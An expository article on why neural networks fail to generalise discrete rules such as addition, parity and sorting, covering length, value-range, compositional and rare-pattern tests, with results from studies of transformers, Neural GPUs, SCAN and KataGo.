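# Why neural networks fail to generalise discrete rules

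## What does it mean for a network to learn a rule and not only fit examples?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. A network can learn arithmetic this way from worked sums. But even if it adds correctly on every sum of the kind it trained on, it may give wrong answers when the numbers are longer, larger or have unusual digits. Researchers call this a failure to generalise a discrete rule.

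A discrete rule is a procedure on symbols that fixes one exact answer for every valid input, whatever its size. Column addition is the standard example. Working from right to left, one adds the two digits in each column to any carry from the column before, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries 1 if the result is 10 or more. Each column has ten possible digits above, ten below and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. Someone who knows them all can add numbers of any length. Parity is a simpler rule that determines whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. The string 10110 has three, so its parity is odd. Computing parity takes only one pass through the string and a single bit of memory, which starts at "even" and switches at every 1.

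*Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (Fujisawa and Kanai, 2022) describes such problems in general as having symbols for inputs and outputs, a finite number of rules that relate the symbols, ideally without exception, and an algorithm that determines the output once the rules are known. Addition, parity, sorting and state tracking (following a variable or an object through a series of changes) all fit this description. A learner that has the few rules needs no further examples, even though the possible inputs are endless.

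### How a network learns and computes

Training usually starts from random weights. The designer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the step as w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(w) for the calculated rates and η for the size of the step. The loss depends only on the training examples, and no rule of addition appears in the formula. The examples come from a training distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which each kind of input appears during training.

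Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or single digits, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each position collect information from other positions. The network scores those positions, converts the scores into shares, and averages the positions' vectors, weighted by the shares. The softmax function converts the scores by raising the constant e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares are always positive and add up to 1. The layer then transforms the vector at each position separately.

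A weighted average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so attention alone could not distinguish the digits of 12 from those of 21. Positional encoding gives the transformer each symbol's position in the sequence. Some designs add a position-dependent vector to each token's vector, and others adjust the attention scores according to the distance between two positions. Either way, a longer input can contain positions or distances that never occurred during training.

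A language model produces its output one token at a time and reads back what it has already produced, so it can write out intermediate steps before its answer. This text is called its chain of thought, or also a scratchpad in small models trained for one task. For 478 + 356, a model might first write that 8 + 6 makes 14, so 4 and carry 1, then that 7 + 5 + 1 makes 13, so 3 and carry 1, then that 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, before giving 834. Without the written steps, the network has to work out all the carries inside its fixed stack of layers. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) credits the scratchpad experiments of Nye and colleagues with the finding that multi-step computation needs such written steps.

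### Why examples do not settle the rule

There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make 8.1 × 10^19 ordered pairs. A training set of one million pairs covers about one pair in 81 trillion. Coverage is still low for much shorter numbers. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports 10 billion possible five-digit sums and training runs of 1 to 4 million examples, which cover at most 0.04% of them.

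Call the million training pairs T. Ordinary addition fits them, and so does this function:

g(a, b) = a + b if the pair (a, b) is in T, and a + b + 1 if it is not.

The two functions are identical on T, so they have the same training loss even though g is wrong on every other pair. Nobody expects a network to learn g, but there are less contrived alternatives. One is column addition in which a carry is dropped after passing through eight columns in a row. An incoming carry passes through a column only when the two digits add up to 9, which happens about one time in ten, so a run of eight is very rare. This procedure gives the wrong sum for roughly nine in a billion random pairs of ten-digit numbers, or some 720 billion pairs in total. A training set of one million random pairs has less than a 1% chance of containing even one of them.

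A shortcut is a computation, like this one, that agrees with the rule on typical training inputs but differs from it on others. A network's learned program is the computation it carries out after training, which may be the rule or a shortcut.

Philosophers know the problem from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022), a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both readings. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with the finite training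 distribution in place of the person's past sums. They add that success on a test set of longer sums is also a finite record, which a modified quaddition could fit too.

Kripke's sceptical argument has less force against networks than against speakers. The sceptic asks what fact makes it true that someone *meant* addition, and he rejects the workings of a machine as an answer. A person testing a network only needs to know whether its answers match the intended rule, which the designers have fixed in advance. A network with fixed weights and a fixed way of choosing its output gives a definite answer to 68 + 57, so there is a fact about whether it matches addition on any given input. The sceptic is still right that no finite list of correct answers establishes that it matches on all of them.

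Examples can determine a rule when combined with an assumption about the kind of function that produced them. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, prove a case for lists. Suppose that deleting items before applying a function gives the same result as deleting them afterwards, and that the same holds for replacing items with other values. Then a single example, in which [2, 3] becomes [3, 2], fixes the output for every list. Take [2, 4, 3]. Deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], so 3 must precede 2 in the output. Deleting the 2 leaves [4, 3], which must also reverse, so 3 must precede 4. Deleting the 3 shows likewise that 4 must precede 2. Only [3, 4, 2] meets all three conditions. Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could raise the same doubt about the assumed symmetries.

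A network has assumptions built in too, though no one can state them as precisely. Its inductive bias is the tendency of its architecture and training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias matters because networks are flexible enough to fit almost anything. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that large networks reach zero training error even when random labels replace the correct ones. To explain why training so often produces a shortcut instead of the rule, we have to explain this bias.

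### Four ways for an input to be new

An input is out of distribution when the training distribution never or almost never produces it. We consider four cases separately because a network may succeed on one and fail on another.

The simplest test of whether a network has learned a rule is to give it inputs longer than any in training. Answering these correctly is called length generalisation. As Barman and colleagues point out, adding digits makes the input longer but doesn't change the rule. The usual statistical guarantees don't apply here because they assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Wei (2026) observes in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that if the training set only has sequences up to length 16, sequences of length 100 have zero probability under the training distribution.

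A test input can also be the same length as the training inputs but contain values outside their range. *Tropical Attention* (2025) treats this case separately from longer inputs and regards success on it as the clearest evidence, in arithmetic tasks, that a model has learned the rule. Fujisawa and Kanai ran a test of this kind, training networks on numbers from 500 to 1,500 and testing them on numbers from 0 to 2,500. For example, 2,300 + 2,100 has as many digits as 1,300 + 1,100, but no number the networks added in training began with a 2.

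An input can also be new because it combines known parts in a new way. The training data may include many sums with a 7 in the tens column of the upper number, and many with a 5 in the tens column of the lower number, but none with both. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives an example using strings of letters. For a model trained on APPL, PALP is a new arrangement of familiar letters. The paper puts APPY in a different category, since it contains a letter the model was not trained on.

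Rare patterns in inputs of a familiar size are the easiest to overlook, and long carries are the main example. *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that adding two random numbers mostly produces short carry chains, so each digit of the answer depends on only a few digits of the input. According to *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), chains of up to four columns account for 99.8% of the probability in random sums, and a chain of length four turns up in about one in 1,200 five-digit sums. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) points out that a chain as long as the numbers becomes exponentially rarer as the numbers grow. For ten-digit numbers, it occurs about once in two billion sums.

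A random test set will rarely contain sums in which many consecutive columns carry, so researchers have to construct them. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trains on numbers from 0 to 999 and then tests on sums like 999 + 999, where every column carries. *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* describes a sampling method that first draws the length of the carry chain and then draws a sum with a chain of that length.

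In practice the four cases overlap. A random twenty-digit sum is longer than a ten-digit one and also more likely to contain a long carry, so a wrong answer alone does not show which kind of novelty caused it.

### Scoring a rule

A discrete rule gives each input one correct answer, so the natural measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of inputs for which the whole output is right. Partial credit is misleading. For example, an eleven-digit sum with one wrong digit scores 91% when graded digit by digit, but if the wrong digit is the first, the answer is off by at least ten billion. For parity, the output is a single bit, so random guessing is right half the time and 50% accuracy is no evidence of learning.

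Exact match can also hide failures on rare inputs. On random ten-digit sums, the adder that loses its carry after eight columns would score 99.9999991%. An average over typical inputs therefore means little unless it is broken down by length, range of values and pattern.

Wei holds that if a rule has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that the network has not learned it at all. This seems too strong. People who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums, as Fujisawa and Kanai acknowledge, and a network could likewise carry out the right steps with a small chance of error at each.

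Small error rates compound over a long procedure. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, and the answer is right only if every step is right, then the chance of a right answer after n steps is p^n. A 100-step procedure succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−εn) on the chance of success, where ε is the error rate per step. The bound is close when ε is small, so in that case the chance of success depends almost entirely on εn, the expected number of errors.

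*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to one half. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the model take roughly ten times as many steps, even though the improvement on a single step looks negligible.

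The estimate p^n assumes that errors are independent, that p is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions, and their own experiments show independence failing. They had language models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models erred later, although models that reasoned in a chain of thought before answering did not show this effect. A model that corrects its own mistakes can also do better than p^n.

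The formula is still useful as a baseline. Random slips at a steady rate make accuracy fall as p^n, and they are equally likely on easy and hard sums of the same length. The defective adder, by contrast, fails whenever a carry has to travel more than eight columns and gets every other sum right.

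## On which inputs do learned rules break?

Researchers have tested networks on longer inputs more than on any other kind of new input, because a short program can generate longer inputs and compute the right answers. They have run fewer experiments with new combinations and rare patterns, but some of those experiments exposed failures in networks that had passed demanding length tests.

### Longer inputs

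In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classification from the theory of computation could predict which networks would succeed on inputs longer than those in training. They trained 20,910 networks across 15 tasks, using inputs of 1 to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing.

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the kind of memory they need. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. Parity is regular, since two states are enough. Deterministic context-free tasks also need a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can take only the top one. To reverse a string, for example, a machine piles up the symbols as it reads them and then takes them off one by one. Context-sensitive tasks, such as writing a string out twice or adding two binary numbers that arrive one after the other, need a tape, on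 which the machine can reach every cell.

The networks also differed in memory. A recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, which is all it retains of the input. An LSTM is an RNN with extra controls on what it stores, which also allow it to count. Delétang and colleagues gave some RNNs a stack and others a tape, and also trained transformers. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

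| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 20 |
| Reversing a string | context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 50 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 20 |
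| Writing a string twice | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Binary addition | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 50 |
| Binary multiplication | context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 50 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 20 |

For the RNNs, the type of memory predicted success fairly well. A plain RNN solved the regular tasks, one with a stack also solved most of the context-free tasks, and one with a tape also solved most of the context-sensitive tasks. No network solved multiplication, probably because the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the input's length. The LSTM could sort because sorting five kinds of symbol requires only five counters.

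Transformers did not fit the hierarchy. They reached the study's success threshold of 90% accuracy on only two of the 15 tasks. These were sorting and deciding whether a string has an even number of places where the symbol changes, which amounts to comparing the first symbol with the last. On parity, one of the simplest tasks in the set, they did no better than guessing.

These scores are higher than average exact-match accuracy would be, because they measure the share of correct output symbols and come from the best run over ten random seeds (which determine the starting weights) and several other settings. On sorting, the transformer averaged 35.7%, while its best run scored 91.9%. On binary addition, the RNN with a tape averaged 74.3%, and its best run scored 100%. Delétang and colleagues reported the maximum because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the rule at all.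 They also warn that an architecture's failure in their experiments does not prove that no weights would let it follow the rule.

Positional encoding is a suspected cause of transformers' failures on longer inputs. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer produced similar values for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different ones for strings of 150. Unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes training with randomly shifted positions, so that the network had seen every test position before. Accuracy on longer inputs improved but remained imperfect, and removing positional encodings had a similar effect.

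One transformer that Delétang and colleagues examined had to work out where a walker ends up on a circle of five places, given a list of steps forward, steps back and pauses. It scored 61.9%, where guessing gives 20%. Its first layer averaged over the whole list, so it computed the share of each kind of move rather than the number. One extra step forward always changes where the walker ends up, but it changes the share by 2.5 percentage points in a list of 40 moves and by only 0.2 points in a list of 500. As the lists got longer, the network's internal values for the five answers moved closer together until it could no longer separate them.

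Transformers have done better at addition when designers chose the data format carefully. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of numbers with 1 to 40 digits, and tested it on 1,000 sums at each length up to 100 digits. They wrote the numbers with the last digit first, because column addition produces the answer in that order. They also labelled each digit with a letter for its position, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They added the labels because models trained on ten-digit sums often went wrong at eleven digits by adding a digit next to the correct one. With these changes and a suitable positional encoding, the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right.

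Ten networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them reached a training loss close to zero and added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer sums ranged from nearly perfect to very poor. Tests on short sums therefore could not have shown which network was best at long ones. In a further experiment with three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data, the ordering also affected accuracy on long sums. Accuracy on long sums could rise or fall during training while accuracy on short sums stayed the same.

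Networks trained on a wider range of lengths generalised much further. Those trained on up to 10 digits failed beyond 10, those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Delétang and colleagues saw a similar threshold in RNNs with a stack, which failed to reverse longer strings if their training strings all had fewer than ten symbols. They suggest that with so few possible strings, the network in effect memorises a table of answers. Zhou and colleagues compared networks with 25 million and 268 million weights and found no consistent gain from the larger size.

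More than 90% of the successful networks' wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and the errors were spread over all positions. Random errors would produce this pattern. An accuracy of 98% on 100-digit sums corresponds to about one error in 5,000 digits.

Zhou and colleagues also found that errors were about as common with carries as without them, and concluded that carrying was not a major obstacle. This evidence is weak for long carries. A carry passes through six or more columns in about one in 24,000 random 100-digit sums, so a set of 1,000 test sums will usually contain no such carry.

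According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), success on longer inputs varies from problem to problem, for reasons that remain unclear. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data, fail to predict this success. The paper mentions addition models that were trained on 30 digits and tested on 60, where more data made little difference beyond a certain amount.

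### Familiar parts in new combinations

The classic test of new combinations is SCAN, a small artificial language that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Each of its 20,910 commands translates into a fixed sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. The words combine by a few rules without exceptions, so anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice".

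Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best network had an exact-match accuracy of 99.8%. They then trained networks on every command without the word "jump", plus "jump" on its own, and tested them on commands that combined "jump" with other words. Accuracy was about 1%. When they trained networks on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required 24 to 48, the best accuracy was about 21%.

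A companion experiment helps to explain the failure with "jump". When Lake and Baroni withheld the combinations of "turn left" in the same way, accuracy was about 90%. The action LTURN still occurred in many training examples, because commands such as "walk left" produce it, whereas JUMP occurred in only one. The networks could handle a word in a new combination if they had already produced its action in many contexts, but not if they had seen only a single definition of the word.

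Later methods overcame the failure with "jump". In *Compositional Generalization through Meta Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2019), Lake trained a network on many versions of the language with the meanings of the action words swapped. The network then translated the new combinations of "jump" almost perfectly, but it still did badly on longer action sequences.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows how the same contrast arises in addition. For part of the analysis, Shintani replaced the neural network with a simple program that adds column by column but can only use column results that occur in its training sums. If the training sums never contain 7 + 5 with no incoming carry, the program cannot do that column. Shintani withheld a random fifth of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the program answered every withheld sum correctly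 because the remaining sums contained every column result it needed.

He then withheld particular pairs of digits in the units column, and the program got every test sum wrong. Allowing it to treat 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 as the same raised the score to 85%. Even with that allowance, it scored zero when tested on sums in which carries continue over several columns. A random split therefore tests very little here, because it removes whole sums from the training data but leaves all the parts that make them up.

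### Rare patterns

The Neural GPU is the best-documented case of a network that passed tests on long inputs and then failed on rare patterns. Kaiser and Sutskever designed it to learn procedures (*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, 2015). It stores the whole input in a grid of numbers and applies the same small operation at every point. Each new value depends only on neighbouring points. The network repeats this operation once for each symbol in the input, so longer inputs get more steps of computation.

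Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. It answered every test case correctly on both tasks, even with 2,000-bit numbers. An LSTM trained on the same additions fell to 73% accuracy at 25 bits and to zero at 100, and a network with a stack scored 88% at 100 bits and zero at 200. But the Neural GPU's perfect scores came from a search over 729 training runs. Many of the trained networks could handle 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few made no errors at 2,000.

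Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) tested Neural GPUs on handmade inputs in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. The trained networks had an exact-match accuracy above 99% on random long numbers, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 bits. In decimal addition, most became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six digits. The chance that a carry travels k places in random binary numbers is 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 places, so neither training nor testing on random sums would reveal the problem.

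Price and colleagues found adders similar to the one imagined earlier, which drops a carry after eight columns. They trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. Trying more seeds would be a poor way to find a correct adder, since Price and colleagues roughly estimated that one run in 200 million would produce a network able to carry over 1,000 digits.

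Adding long carries to the training data moved the point of failure to the edge of the new training range. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in them could be longer than 20. The networks learned to handle carries of that length but still failed at 30.

A network trained to multiply made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit products. It could also multiply 2 by 2, but it gave nonsense when 99 zeros preceded each 2. One such network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way. Networks trained with different seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several of them would remove these errors, but it would not help with long carries, where every network failed.

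*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) made the training much more reliable. All of the trained networks had error rates below 1% on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. That is an advance over finding a few good networks among 729, but a network could have an error rate below 1% on random inputs and still fail on every long carry.

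Wei reports that a network built from repeated local operations, trained on additions of length 16, reached 100% accuracy at length 1,000,000. However, the longest carry in a random sum grows very slowly as the sum gets longer. In a random decimal sum with a million columns, it usually passes through only five or six of them. A perfect score on very long sums is therefore evidence about long carries only if some of those sums were constructed to contain them.

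Transformers show a related weakness on a task even simpler than addition. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu et al., 2023) tests them on strings made of three kinds of instruction, each followed by a bit. "Write" means store the bit, "ignore" means skip it, and the bit after "read" must match the one most recently stored. A program can do this perfectly with one bit of memory.

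In the training strings, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the networks on strings of the same length in which 98% or 10% of the instructions were "ignore". A small LSTM made no errors on either kind. The transformers were right nearly all the time but made scattered mistakes, at rates that varied irregularly between trained networks. Because they made mistakes on both kinds of string, long gaps between storing and reading cannot explain all of the errors.

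The training strings contained few long gaps. Since "write" and "read" were equally common, one training instruction in ten stored a bit. The chance that a "read" retrieves a bit stored more than 100 instructions earlier is therefore 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. In strings with 98% "ignore", the chance is more than one in three for a "read" that comes late enough. Of the remedies that Liu and colleagues tried, adding strings with such long gaps to the training data reduced the errors most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the isolated wrong digits in their long sums may have the same cause.

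KataGo, a much more capable system, has also failed on a rare pattern. It plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and learned mostly from games against itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. This rule is exact, but a strong player has to judge many moves ahead whether a group will survive. KataGo's neural network learned to make that judgement from its games.

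In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by leading KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed ring and then surrounding the ring. KataGo behaved as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat Go programs, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

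In Go, unlike addition, researchers didn't need to know the difficult pattern in advance. They found it by training an opponent to exploit KataGo's mistakes. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They used a version of KataGo that had already been trained on hand-constructed ring positions, trained another version against a series of new attackers, and replaced the usual kind of network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other forms of the ring strategy. As with the 20-digit carries, training on examples of the failure fixed those examples but not the underlying judgement.

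### One failed test can have several causes

Looking for a single missing ability behind all these failures can be a mistake, as Shintani's main experiment shows. He trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and tested them on three-digit sums. The networks failed almost completely, even though the training data contained all 200 column cases and so covered every piece of the rule.

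The first obstacle was the layout of the sums. A network with an ordinary positional encoding, trained on sums of the form 49+07=056, scored 92% on that layout. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Several positional encodings designed for arithmetic did not noticeably raise exact-match accuracy. Including the longer layout in the training data raised accuracy on it to 44%, but lowered accuracy on the original layout.

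Networks that had seen both layouts still scored below 1% on every kind of sum with real three-digit numbers. The training sums only used numbers below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1 and equalled the carry from the tens column. The networks continued to treat this digit as a sign of a carry even when it should have been, say, 5. Adding training examples chosen to correct this changed the behaviour, but adding the same amount of data without such examples did not. With the chosen examples, the networks got the first two digits of the answer right on 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none.

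Exact-match accuracy on those sums was still only 3%. When the networks got the first two digits right, they usually got the last two wrong. Shintani compared several equal-sized sets of additional training examples, starting from networks in which the carry problem had already been reduced. Examples that taught only the upper digits made almost no difference. Those that taught the lower digits helped somewhat, and the most effective ones taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, accuracy was 70% with this last set and 42% with the control set. The networks had apparently learned to produce each half of the answer, but not both together.

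In a larger version of the network, nearly all the remaining errors of this kind were in the tens digit. The digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. A final set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit answer, from 66% to 82%.

An exact-match score near zero on three-digit sums would have hidden all of these differences. The first repairs would also have looked useless, because each removed one cause of failure but left others that still made the answer wrong.

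The networks had only one or two layers, and a single researcher ran the experiments, so the same sequence of problems may not appear in larger models. The order also depends partly on the method, since each problem became visible only after Shintani had repaired the one before it. Because the repairs added training examples, the later scores no longer measure how far a network can generalise from two-digit sums alone. The evidence that the causes are separate is stronger. The added examples for the carry, for joining the two halves of the answer and for the tens digit each worked better than a control set of other examples. For the layout, Shintani compared the added examples only with changes to the positional encoding.

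### What random tests miss

The rarer a failure is, the more random tests it usually takes to find. If a network fails on a fraction q of typical inputs, it passes N random tests without an error with probability (1 − q)^N. A thousand correct answers in a row therefore imply, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But a network could fail every time on a pattern that occurs once in a million inputs and still almost certainly pass all thousand tests.

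A pattern too rare to affect the score on a random test usually has little effect on the training loss either, and so on the weights. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data is therefore least informative about the kinds of input the network has trained on least. SCAN's random split and its "jump" split contained commands from the same small language, but accuracy was 99.8% on the random split and about 1% on the "jump" split.

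Constructed tests avoid this problem, but a researcher has to choose which difficult quantity to vary. For addition, the easy choice is the distance a carry travels, because the procedure shows that it can be any length. For a flip-flop string, it is the distance between storing a bit and reading it. A researcher can vary either distance while keeping the input length fixed. In Go, no such quantity was known until an attacker had found the rings.

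A network that passes a constructed test may still fail a harder one of the same type. The Neural GPUs trained on 20-digit carries passed at 20 digits but failed at 30, so a test that stopped at 20 would not have revealed the failure. Tests are informative when they go well past the hardest training examples, including any that the designers added to fix earlier failures.

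## What has a network learned when it gets the training inputs right?

Zhou and colleagues' ten adders did equally well on short sums but differed on long ones, so they must have learned different programs. To find out what a trained network computes, researchers record where its attention goes, and they overwrite one part of the computation or remove it (an ablation) to see which answers change.

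### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort randomly ordered lists of K different whole numbers between 1 and N. The networks wrote out the numbers one at a time, from smallest to largest. In most experiments, the training lists had 16 numbers. The networks had two layers, each with a single attention head (one set of attention scores), and no positional encoding.

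At each step, the network must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. One attention layer is enough for this in principle, so the second layer was spare capacity.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. All of the networks learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, others got almost every list wrong, and almost none fell in between. Removing the first attention layer broke all of them. The researchers call a network single-stage if it can sort without the second attention layer and two-stage if it can't. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks failed.

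In a single-stage network, attention goes mostly to the correct next number but partly to somewhat larger ones. The rest of the network then has to identify the next number from a blend of several candidates. At the training length, an average of 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the attention. At eight times that length the average was 8.7, so the blend became much harder to separate.

A two-stage network narrows the search with each attention layer. At typical distances between neighbouring numbers, the first layer picked the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for its search. To test this, they took networks that had just written 250, forced the first layer to attend to a larger number of their choice, and recorded where the second layer's attention went. It usually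 went to a number between 250 and the chosen one. The second layer's target rose with the chosen number, then levelled off at about 300.

The two layers' roles also depend on the size of the gap to the next number. When the next number was only one higher, most two-stage networks got it right even without the second attention layer. For gaps of 20 or more, the answer depended mainly on the second layer. Redirecting its attention to a different number nearly always changed the answer to that number, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output almost never did.

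### A rare case that becomes the usual one

Even at the training length, single-stage networks could not sort lists of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 41 to 56 in shuffled order, although two-stage networks could. Random training lists would almost never reveal this failure. With 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 256, about two lists in 10^23 consist entirely of consecutive integers, and a training run used only about 250 million lists.

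Close neighbours become more common as lists get longer. There are C(N, K) ways to choose K different numbers from 1 to N. To count the lists in which two given neighbours in the sorted order differ by exactly 1, treat those two as a single item. That leaves K − 1 items to choose from N − 1 places, so the probability is C(N − 1, K − 1)/C(N, K), which equals K/N. The same argument gives the chance that several gaps in a row all equal 1. For N = 512:

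| Numbers in the list | A given gap equals 1 | Five given gaps in a row all equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1% | 1 in 66 million |
| 64 | 12.5% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 256 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

Pairs of consecutive numbers are not especially rare, even in short lists. A list of 16 has 15 gaps and contains 0.47 such pairs on average, so a network that mishandled them all could not have reached perfect accuracy. Long runs are rare in short lists, but in lists of 256, half of all gaps equal 1 and runs are common. The failure on longer inputs is therefore largely a failure on a rare pattern, like a long carry in addition, except that this pattern becomes common as the input grows.

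Further experiments support this explanation. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of different lengths, with numbers from 1 to 256. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the steps right in fully consecutive lists. This is still poor, because at that rate a network would get 31 steps in a row right only about 3% of the time if errors were independent. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64, where a quarter of the gaps equal 1, got every step right.

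However, every network failed abruptly when the gaps between numbers exceeded a certain size, and this limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists. A network trained only on lists of closely spaced numbers may therefore be unable to sort a short list of widely spaced ones.

The number of layers alone does not determine whether a network can sort long lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, networks that did not need their second layer could also sort long lists, as could networks with only one layer. The ablation therefore predicts failure only for networks with one head per layer. Among networks with four single-head layers, those that needed only the first layer failed on longer lists and all the others succeeded.

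### What decides which algorithm forms

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose which algorithm the networks learned by changing the size of the random starting weights. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising it to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer instead made none two-stage. Their explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights has larger gradients and so learns sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has developed any useful structure, little loss remains to make the second layer contribute.

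The difficulty of the task relative to the size of the network also mattered. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers ranged up to 64, but most were two-stage when they ranged up to 512. Longer vectors had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, all networks were two-stage when the vectors had 32 entries, and none were when the vectors had 80.

The result reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, so using both layers is not always safer. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some networks again used the second attention layer and others did not, but now those that did not use it did better on longer lists.

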